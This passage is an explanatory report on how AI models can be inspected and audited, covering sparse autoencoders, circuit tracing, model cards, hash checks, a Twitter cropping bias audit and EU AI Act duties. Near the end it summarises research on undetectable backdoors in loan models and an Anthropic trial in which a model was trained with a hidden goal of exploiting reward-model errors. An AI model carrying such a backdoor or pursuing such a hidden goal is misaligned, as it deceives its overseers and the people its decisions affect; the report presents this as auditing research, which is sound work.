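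In 2024, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic applied the method to large commercial models. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three autoencoders on the model's middle layer, with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, as ckodser recounts in *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*. One feature they examined by hand was for the Golden Gate Bridge.

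### Does the model use these features?

An autoencoder can rebuild the activations well without finding the features the model uses. Suppose the first and third features of the pentagon are both present at full strength. Their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of the second feature. An autoencoder that can use only one feature at a time will represent the point as the second feature at a strength of 0.62 and rebuild it perfectly, although the second feature is absent.

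*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of failure in artificial data whose true features were known. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

Other researchers have tested whether the features are useful in practice. Suppose a company wants to detect prompts that ask for help with something harmful. A simple tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples of the model's activations. A linear probe calculates

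p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

where p is the estimated probability that the prompt is harmful, and w has one weight for each number in x. If an autoencoder has a clean feature for harmful intent, a classifier that uses this feature might work better than the probe on prompts unlike the training examples.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at recognising harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at a conference the same year, came to a similar conclusion for a range of datasets. Autoencoders occasionally did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

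The laboratories have reacted differently. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* introduces a large new collection of such tools but says the team has given basic research on them a lower priority. Anthropic is still developing the method, and its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 includes early work on a new variant.

Comparisons with probes are a somewhat unfair test of autoencoders as a way of understanding a model. A researcher who trains a probe already knows what to look for and has labelled examples of it. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it may find a feature that nobody had thought to look for. The 9% result is more worrying, because it suggests that many of the features an autoencoder finds may not be the model's own.

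### Tracing one answer

A list of active features doesn't show what the model does with them. To find out, researchers use transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but imitate a calculation rather than describe its result. A transcoder receives the input to one of the blocks of ordinary units between a transformer's attention steps and has to predict the block's output.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, compared the two methods on a small language model whose true features they knew. They designed it so that only 8 of the 8,192 units in each block could be active at a time. To check that the units had recognisable meanings, they had another language model describe 100 of them and use the descriptions to predict whether each unit would respond to new passages. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for units in an ordinary model that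 predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing.

The transcoder then recovered the units' directions better than the autoencoder. The average cosine between a true direction and the closest one found was 0.71 (about 45 degrees) for the transcoder and 0.47 (about 62 degrees) for the autoencoder, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even the transcoder's directions were therefore far from the true ones, although the researchers had given it the right number of features.

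At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to draw attribution graphs, diagrams of how a model's features led to one particular output. In their version, a feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. They make a graph as follows:

1. They run the model on a prompt and record which transcoder features are active.
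2. They add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the model's, so that the total is exactly right. They also fix the attention shares at the values the model used for this prompt.
3. They calculate the strength of each arrow by multiplying the activity of the feature it starts from by the weight that connects the two features. If the activity is 4 and the weight is 0.5, the arrow adds 2 to the input of the next feature.
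4. They remove the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.
5. They group features with similar meanings by hand, then change some of these features in the original model to check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model produced "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin also contributed. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California,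 which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model's output changed to "Sacramento".

This is stronger evidence than a model's written reasoning, because the researchers changed a supposed step inside the model and got the answer they expected. But Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are among the successes, and even these cover a small fraction of what the model does.

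The error nodes can hide much of a model's computation. Without them, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original model in only half of their test cases. The tests used prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The graphs are also hard to read because they often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows after the removals.

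Holding the attention shares fixed also means that the graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. If a shop's assistant paid attention to a laptop's brand and ignored its battery life, an investigator may want to know why.

### Describing activations in sentences

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that produces ordinary sentences instead of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two modified copies of the model being studied. One copy receives the activations for a single token and writes a description of them. The other receives only this description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals.

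Nothing in this goal requires the description to be true, or even readable, since the two copies could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text, and they penalised the writer for drifting too far from normal language. They measured success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations ÷ error of always guessing the average)

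The score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. A score of 0.7 means the rebuilt activations have 30% of the squared error that would result from always guessing the average activation.

The method helped Anthropic trace a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions of its activations suggested that the model kept representing the user as really being a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to check the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated answers.

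The researchers also used the descriptions to change the model's behaviour. While Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme, the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse and changing related words to match. They rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, then pushed the model's activations in the direction of the difference. The model often ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", although such changes worked only about half the time.

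The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about a dynasty, for example, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when a detail is wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. An investigator can check a claim about the text by reading it, but a claim about what the model believes is much harder to check.

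### Training a network with few connections

Guide Labs makes its models more readable by adding a module of labelled concepts near the output, while OpenAI has tried to simplify the whole network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, gradually reducing the share they kept. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread one concept over many units.

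The researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while it still performed well. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark, then copies the mark's type to the place where the quoted text should end. The network still does the task if the researchers switch off everything outside the circuit, but does it badly if they switch off only the circuit.

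Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the network averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so a long nested list should look like a simple one. The network did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability, whose workings the researchers could not read.

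Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as ordinary models of comparable capability. If the time grew in proportion, a chatbot reply that now takes 5 seconds would take about 8 to 83 minutes. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. Interpreting a circuit is also slow, and the researchers needed about a day for each of the three simple-looking ones they worked through.

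Gao and colleagues' results on size complicate W3C's claim about complexity. Making a network sparser without changing its size improved its readability but reduced its capability. Enlarging it while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both. The larger network had more units, but each had fewer connections, so it was less entangled. However, they acknowledge that keeping networks this readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge.

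Follow-up work has also used small models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a person could understand single weights. They removed one weight at a time, found the places in a text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A good rule identifies where the weight matters and where it doesn't. Suppose removing a weight raises the prediction error from 2.00 to 2.10. If restoring it only where the rule applies brings the error down to 2.02, the rule accounts for 80% of the weight's effect. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply should then make little difference.

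The researchers required a rule to account for at least 75% of a weight's effect and tested it on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model reliably passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with 70 million parameters. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no simple rule, even in a model that OpenAI designed to be readable.

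Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina's model limits the number of active units instead of the number of weights, which may be more efficient. In their experiments, a network with 8 active units per block predicted text as well as one with 64 if its blocks had about 2.3 times as many units in total. For a story about a hungry boy looking for something to eat, 11 units alone gave the word "eat" 95% of its original probability. But with only those units switched off, "eat" kept 20% of its probability, so they weren't the whole explanation. The model has only five layers and was trained on short children's stories, so it is very different from a commercial chatbot.

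### What a partial account can establish

All these methods leave much of the computation unexplained, and critics can reasonably ask whether they explain the part that matters. Gao and colleagues think more capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, W3C would be right about complexity even with perfect tools, because no explanation would be short enough for a person to follow.

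Researchers can reply that partial accounts already help them find specific faults, such as the badly translated training data and the mistake with long lists. The descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations did not have to be complete, or even entirely accurate, to be useful, because they suggested where to look and the researchers could confirm the fault by reading the data. Someone might have found the same fault by searching the data for English prompts with Russian answers, but only after suspecting that the data was the cause.

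Anthropic also ran a comparison that helps answer this doubt. AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately trained to behave badly. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations found the root cause of the behavior more often than agents with other tools, and some found it without seeing the training data responsible. Anthropic developed the method and ran the test itself, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

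The reply works for finding faults but not for ruling them out. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a bank's model uses applicants' gender. If she finds a feature that responds to gender, and suppressing it changes the decisions, she has good evidence that the model uses gender. If she finds no such feature, the information could still be in the part that the autoencoder failed to rebuild, or spread over several features with harmless names. She would learn more from the test with paired applications, though it would not detect every indirect influence.

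### What people can explore in a browser

Researchers have published feature dictionaries for several language models small enough to run in a browser. A feature dictionary is the set of features that an autoencoder or transcoder has learned. The largest collection is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind made for its open Gemma 3 models.

| Model | Parameters | Published dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
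| Gemma 3 270M | 270 million | autoencoders and transcoders for every layer, cross-layer transcoders |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | autoencoders and transcoders for every layer, cross-layer transcoders |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | autoencoders and transcoders for every layer |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | autoencoder for one middle layer |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 2 billion | autoencoder for one middle layer |

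At 4 bits per weight, these models take up about 135 MB to 2 GB. The dictionaries can be larger than the models. Gemma 3 270M represents each token as 640 numbers, so an autoencoder with 262,144 features for just one layer has about 336 million weights, more than the whole model. Google DeepMind also offers a version with about 16,000 features, which has about 21 million weights and would be practical for a web page.

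A developer whose web page runs Gemma 3 270M could show visitors which features are active as the model writes. She would have to make the model's graph output the activations of the layer the autoencoder was trained on, then run them through the autoencoder. The autoencoder may fit less well if she has compressed the model or trained it further. Google DeepMind made separate autoencoders for the base and chat versions of each Gemma model.

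Neuronpedia is a website where people can, without writing code, look up a feature, read the passages that activate it, strengthen it to see how the model's text changes, and explore attribution graphs. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a demonstration on the site, introduces features of Gemma 3 27B that are relevant to safety. Language models wrote many of the features' labels, so the labels need checking.

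In May 2026, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that visitors to Neuronpedia could chat with a model and read descriptions of its activations. They warn that the descriptions can be wrong. Through an API, researchers can request up to 120 explanations an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens. The feature supports Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Even at 4 bits per weight, these models take up about 13.5 GB and 35 GB, which is too much for most visitors' browsers.

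A visitor can learn a lot about a public model from Neuronpedia, but little about the assistant on a shop's website unless the shop uses the same model. Even then, the shop's instructions and any further training could change which features matter.

Gemma Scope 2 does not cover Gemini Nano, the model that Chrome installs, even though Google makes both model families. A Gemma dictionary would not work for Gemini Nano, because the dictionary's directions describe the activations of one layer in one particular model. Researchers would need Gemini Nano's activations to train a new dictionary, but the Prompt API returns only text, so they would first have to run the model in weights.bin outside Chrome. Edge's Phi-4-mini would be easier to study, since Microsoft publishes the weights and anyone with enough computing power could record the activations and train an autoencoder on them.

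## What can documents and audits establish without reading the network?

People can find out who made a model, which version is on their computer and how often it fails on a chosen set of pictures without understanding its weights. Some of this is in the developer's documents. An outsider can find the rest by examining the model file or counting the model's mistakes.

### Model cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document with each model, stating what it is for, how they tested it and where it fails. They suggested nine headings. A card for the blur model might contain these invented entries:

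| Heading | Entry for the blur model |
|---|---|
| Model details | version 2.1, convolutional network, 2 million weights, contact address |
| Intended use | one or two callers within 3 metres of a webcam; not for identifying people |
| Factors | skin tone, sex, lighting, headsets, wheelchairs |
| Metrics | overlap between the model's outline and a hand-drawn one |
| Evaluation data | 2,000 frames from volunteers in 20 countries |
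| Training data | 60,000 frames from paid volunteers, outlined by hand |
| Quantitative analyses | overlap 0.95 on average, 0.93 for darker skin, 0.88 in dim light |
| Ethical considerations | a failure can show a caller's home to colleagues |
| Caveats and recommendations | not tested with moving backgrounds |

Google publishes a model card for MediaPipe Selfie Segmentation, a similar small model that web pages can run. The card gives separate results by region, skin tone and gender, and rules out surveillance and identity recognition as uses.

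Such results can mislead even when every number is right. The usual measure of overlap is the number of pixels inside both outlines divided by the number inside at least one. Suppose a caller covers 12,000 pixels and the model gets everything right except a hand of 240 pixels, which it blurs. The overlap is 11,760 / 12,000, or 0.98, which looks excellent on a model card even though the caller's whole hand is blurred.

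Readers also have to take the developer's word for most of the card. They can't tell whether some of the test frames were in the training data, which would make the results look too good, or whether the developer left out a test that went badly. An ordinary card also doesn't prove that it describes the file on the video-call page, which may be an older version or a quantised copy.

Many model cards omit the information outsiders most need. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Complexity may explain some of these gaps, because the limits of a general-purpose model are hard to list. But developers can test a model and report the results without understanding how it works.

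### Cards that a browser could display

W3C suggests in its risk register that developers publish model cards in a form that software can find, so that the browser could show users a model's limits and performance. It also suggests keeping lists of acceptable sources and grading models from A to F, so that users could enable only those above a certain grade. One contributor wonders whether cards could name the people or companies responsible for a model.

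These ideas have moved slowly. Participants discussed model cards at a W3C workshop in 2020. In early 2024, Hazaël-Massieux was still asking which data format the cards should use and how software would find them. He also wanted W3C to look at the models that browsers use to answer requests from web pages. That September, in a TAG discussion, Yasskin (2024) asked Denicola, who was designing an interface for such requests, how the information in model cards should reach web developers and the end users who have to judge a website's output. Yasskin noted that he was not speaking for the group.

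No browser appears to find and display the cards for models that web pages supply, and these cards have no agreed format or address. Hugging Face's cards come closest to being machine-readable, because many begin with structured data such as the licence and the training datasets.

In a simple design, the site would publish a card that includes the model's hash, and the browser would show the card only if the downloaded file had the same hash. However, a page can download a model in pieces or decrypt it in a script, and the browser would have no single file to check. The browser would also be repeating the developer's claims, and users might trust these claims more because they appear in the browser's own window. W3C notes that sites could claim to comply with laws and principles without doing so, and considers third-party audits important for that reason.

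### What the largest developers disclose

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures how much companies disclose about their main models. Researchers score each company on 100 indicators covering subjects such as training data, the model itself and its effects after release. In the December 2025 edition, the newest found, 13 companies averaged 41 points. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks.

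The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before it fell. The drop occurred partly because the researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and made several stricter. They also scored four companies that they describe as new, and all four did badly. But companies cooperated less as well. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. Among the companies in both editions, Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, while IBM and Writer improved.

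Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on the indicators for information about the model itself, one of which covers basic facts such as the model's size, its architecture and the kinds of input it accepts. A company can state the number of parameters in one line, whether there are a million or a trillion, so complexity cannot be the reason for leaving it out. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency currently depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

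Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee a high score. The five developers of open-weight models outscored the eight others on average, but two of the five, DeepSeek and Alibaba, got only 32 and 26 points.

The index is also an imperfect guide to browsers. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Gemini 2.5 as the model scored for Google, so Google's score does not cover Gemini Nano, the model in Chrome. A high score shows that a company has published a lot, but it doesn't prove that the company's statements are true.

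### Checking which model is on the computer

Comparing hashes lets a user check a model's identity without trusting its documentation. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing even one weight produces a completely different hash, so a mismatch doesn't show how much of the model has changed.

Because a hash does not show who made a file, the developer can add a digital signature, a code computed from the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models in 2025. A valid signature shows where a model came from, but not whether the model is biased.

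When a script on a web page downloads a file, it can already give the browser the expected hash, and the browser rejects the file if it doesn't match. This would stop an outside host from quietly replacing blur.onnx with another model. It doesn't protect visitors from the site itself, which can change both the model and the expected hash.

Knowing exactly which model file a browser is using matters most when the model updates without notice, as browser-supplied models can. Suppose an auditor tests a browser's model in May, finds that it misses 2% of scam messages, and publishes the result with the file's hash. If a user's file has a different hash in June, the 2% figure may no longer apply. Browser makers could publish the hash of every model they release, with a note on what changed, without explaining what the weights mean or disclosing the training data.

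A public log that nobody can secretly edit would add another check. Browsers already rely on such logs for the certificates that identify websites. If a browser maker gave one user a special version of a model, that version's hash would be missing from the log, even if its signature was valid.

Users cannot hash a model that stays on a server, but when the original weights are public, a researcher can compare the server's answers with those of a copy. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin did this for services that offered Meta's Llama models. They collected many answers to the same prompts and tested whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. Answers from 11 of the 31 services did not match those of Meta's published weights. The cause could be as ordinary as quantisation, but customers had no simple way to know about it. Outsiders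 cannot run this test on a model like GPT-6 Astra because they have no reference copy.

### How Twitter's researchers measured a skew

Once auditors know which model they have, they can test how it behaves. For example, Twitter used a neural network to predict which point in a large photograph people would look at first, then cropped the preview around that point. In September 2020, users posted tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, and the previews often showed the white face. Twitter replied that it had tested the model for racial and gender bias before launch and found none.

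People share surprising examples, so a few of them don't establish a general skew. Three researchers at the company, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, therefore tested the model systematically and published the results in 2021 as *Image Cropping on Twitter*. They used photographs of celebrities whose sex and race were recorded in a public database, joined them in random pairs and counted how often the model chose someone from each group. Without a skew, each group should be chosen half the time.

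| Comparison | Group favoured | Distance from an even split | Pairs needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| women and men | women | 8 points | at least 150 |
| white and Black people | white people | 4 points | at least 600 |
| white and Black women | white women | 7 points | at least 196 |
| white and Black men | white men | 2 points | at least 2,401 |

The last column comes from a standard formula. If a model has no preference, the share of wins in n independent pairs stays within 0.98/√n of one half in about 95% of tests. With 600 pairs, that margin is 4 percentage points. Someone who posts 20 pairs has a margin of 22 points and could easily miss every difference in the table.

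The researchers also checked a complaint that the model cropped pictures of women to their bodies. In about 3 of every 100 pictures in each group, the model centred the crop somewhere other than the head, usually on something like the number on a sports shirt. They found no sign that this happened more to women.

None of these measurements required an explanation of why the network gave some faces higher scores. The researchers did find one contributing factor outside the network, in ordinary code that used only the highest-scoring point. This meant that a tiny difference in scores had a large effect on the picture. If one face scored 0.61 and the other 0.60, the preview showed only the first.

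Twitter's remedy did not depend on the network's workings either. In May 2021, it began showing ordinary photographs in full in its mobile apps, so they no longer needed automatic cropping. A model with more equal results across groups would still have cropped out half of the people in the test. The researchers argued that people should decide how to crop their own pictures, and that a fairness score could not capture all the harm of being cropped out.

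Twitter then published the model and offered prizes for finding further faults. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered artificial portraits step by step and found that making a face slimmer, younger or lighter-skinned tended to raise its score. The original test had not checked for preferences about age or weight, and they were found only after an outsider had a copy of the model.

The main weakness of testing by behaviour is that an audit finds only the kinds of faults the auditor thinks to test for. An audit that finds no faults also gives only a limited guarantee. If a model makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen inputs, its true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 faultless frames, an auditor can say with the same confidence that the blur model fails on less than about 1% of similar frames. At thirty frames a second, a 1% failure rate would still mean 18 failures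 a minute.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, shows how a dishonest supplier could hide a secret rule in a bank's loan model. Anyone with the supplier's key could then turn a refusal into an acceptance by slightly changing an application. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an auditor who sees only the model's decisions could not find even one application that the rule affects in any practical amount of time. For one special kind of network, the paper proves that the weights and training data wouldn't reveal the rule either. The proof is not evidence that suppliers do this.

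### What more access adds

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues compared kinds of access that a company might give an auditor. For the bank's loan model, they would allow the following:

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | compare decisions on paired applications that differ only in gender |
| Some internal values | also see how close each decision was |
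| Weights | search efficiently for inputs that cause failures, train the model further, examine internal features |
| Records and documents | check whether past decisions in the training data were discriminatory, and read the bank's own test results |

Having the weights makes some searches much faster. Suppose an auditor wants to know which small changes to a camera frame would most affect the blur model's output for one pixel. A computer with the weights can calculate the effect of each of the 110,592 inputs in a single calculation that takes a few times as long as an ordinary run. With outputs alone, the direct method is to change one input at a time, which takes 110,592 extra runs. Quicker approximations exist but are less reliable.

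Further training can also reveal abilities that a model normally doesn't show. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to pick a lock, an auditor who sees only the refusal can't tell whether the chatbot lacks the knowledge. A little training on other answers may be enough to reveal the knowledge.

Casper and colleagues consider the records just as important, since they show an auditor where to look. A 2025 trial at Anthropic supports this view. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden goal of earning high scores from the systems that rate models during training, including by exploiting those systems' known errors. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the goal. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did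 not discover it. This was a single trial with a deliberately altered model, and because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, the trial doesn't show which mattered more.

Companies worry that giving auditors the weights could lead to theft. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors don't need their own copy. They could run their analyses through a restricted interface or on the company's premises, as financial auditors do with confidential accounts. The company would still know what the auditor was testing, which is a problem if it wants to hide something.

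### Do models on users' devices make audits easier?

A model that runs in the browser gives outsiders part of this access without anyone's permission. An auditor can save the blur model and run it on a million pictures, and the site can't notice the test, limit the number of runs or replace the model halfway through, as the provider of a remote model could.

File formats make the next steps harder. Developers export browser models for inference, so the files usually omit what is needed for training. Tools can often convert an ONNX file back into a trainable form, but some operations may not convert. A quantised model's outputs move in small jumps, so the auditor can only approximate how a slight change to an input or a weight affects them. These problems delay an expert by days or weeks, which is a different kind of obstacle from not having the weights.

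An auditor's legal position depends partly on the model's licence. Microsoft released Phi-4-mini, the model in Edge's trial, under a licence that permits almost any use, so researchers can test it, change it and publish the results. Google has not released Gemini Nano under such a licence, so an auditor who takes its file apart may face legal risk. In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test models in good faith. Such a promise would also help researchers who test local models, and would require little of a browser maker.

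No local file includes the training records. For that kind of access, outsiders depend on the developer or the law.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes several notice and documentation duties, which start on different dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of these dates.

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
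|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system | providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated text, pictures, sound and video so that software can detect it | providers | 2 August 2026; by 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data | deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest | deployers | 2 August 2026 |
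| Document general-purpose models and summarise their training content | providers | 2 August 2025; by 2 August 2027 for older models |
| Meet the documentation and notice rules for high-risk systems | providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

A provider develops a system or commissions one, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. From 2 December 2026, the four duties on notice, marking and labelling apply to both old and new systems. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine for breaking the marking rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

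The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain which products need a notice that people are dealing with AI. A shop's chatbot does, unless this is obvious. Translation tools, spam filters and text completion do not, because people don't have an exchange with them. An assistant that books a train ticket must identify itself as AI to anyone it deals with and say whom it is acting for. It must also remind its own user that it is AI at important steps, such as when it asks for authorisation. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

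These rules cover little of what happened with Chrome's 4 GB file. They concern conversations with a system and the content it produces, so a browser maker can apparently install a model without telling users and still comply. The Commission also exempts the makers of free and open-source components, such as a model on its own, that other companies build into their systems. If a shop builds a chatbot with such a model and offers it under its own name, the shop is the provider and has to give the required notice.

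The documentation duties for general-purpose models mostly benefit regulators and business customers. The public gets a summary of the training content, while the detailed technical file goes to the EU's AI Office on request. Open-source developers don't have to prepare the technical file unless their model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Massa, Grech and Scicluna, lawyers in Malta, note that the Commission has had stronger powers to enforce these duties since August 2026.

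The delay matters more for the woman whose bank refused her a loan. The Act classes most systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk. The rules that the Omnibus delayed until December 2027 include the bank's duty to tell her that such a system helped make the decision.

She already has some rights under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had led to the result. A complex formula would not be enough, even if it left nothing out. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the company's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

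The Omnibus also strengthened audits. The AI Office can now order companies to give it access to their AI systems and explain them, and it can appoint independent experts to help. This power covers systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions. It seems to include an assistant that Google builds into Chrome on its own model. The results go to the authorities, however, and private researchers get no right of access.

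The other change concerns the data an audit needs. Twitter's researchers could compare results by race only because a public database recorded it, and European law restricts the use of such data. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to look for bias, under strict safeguards. The Omnibus also allows, but does not require, providers and deployers of other systems to do so when the check is strictly necessary, for example because the bias could lead to illegal discrimination.
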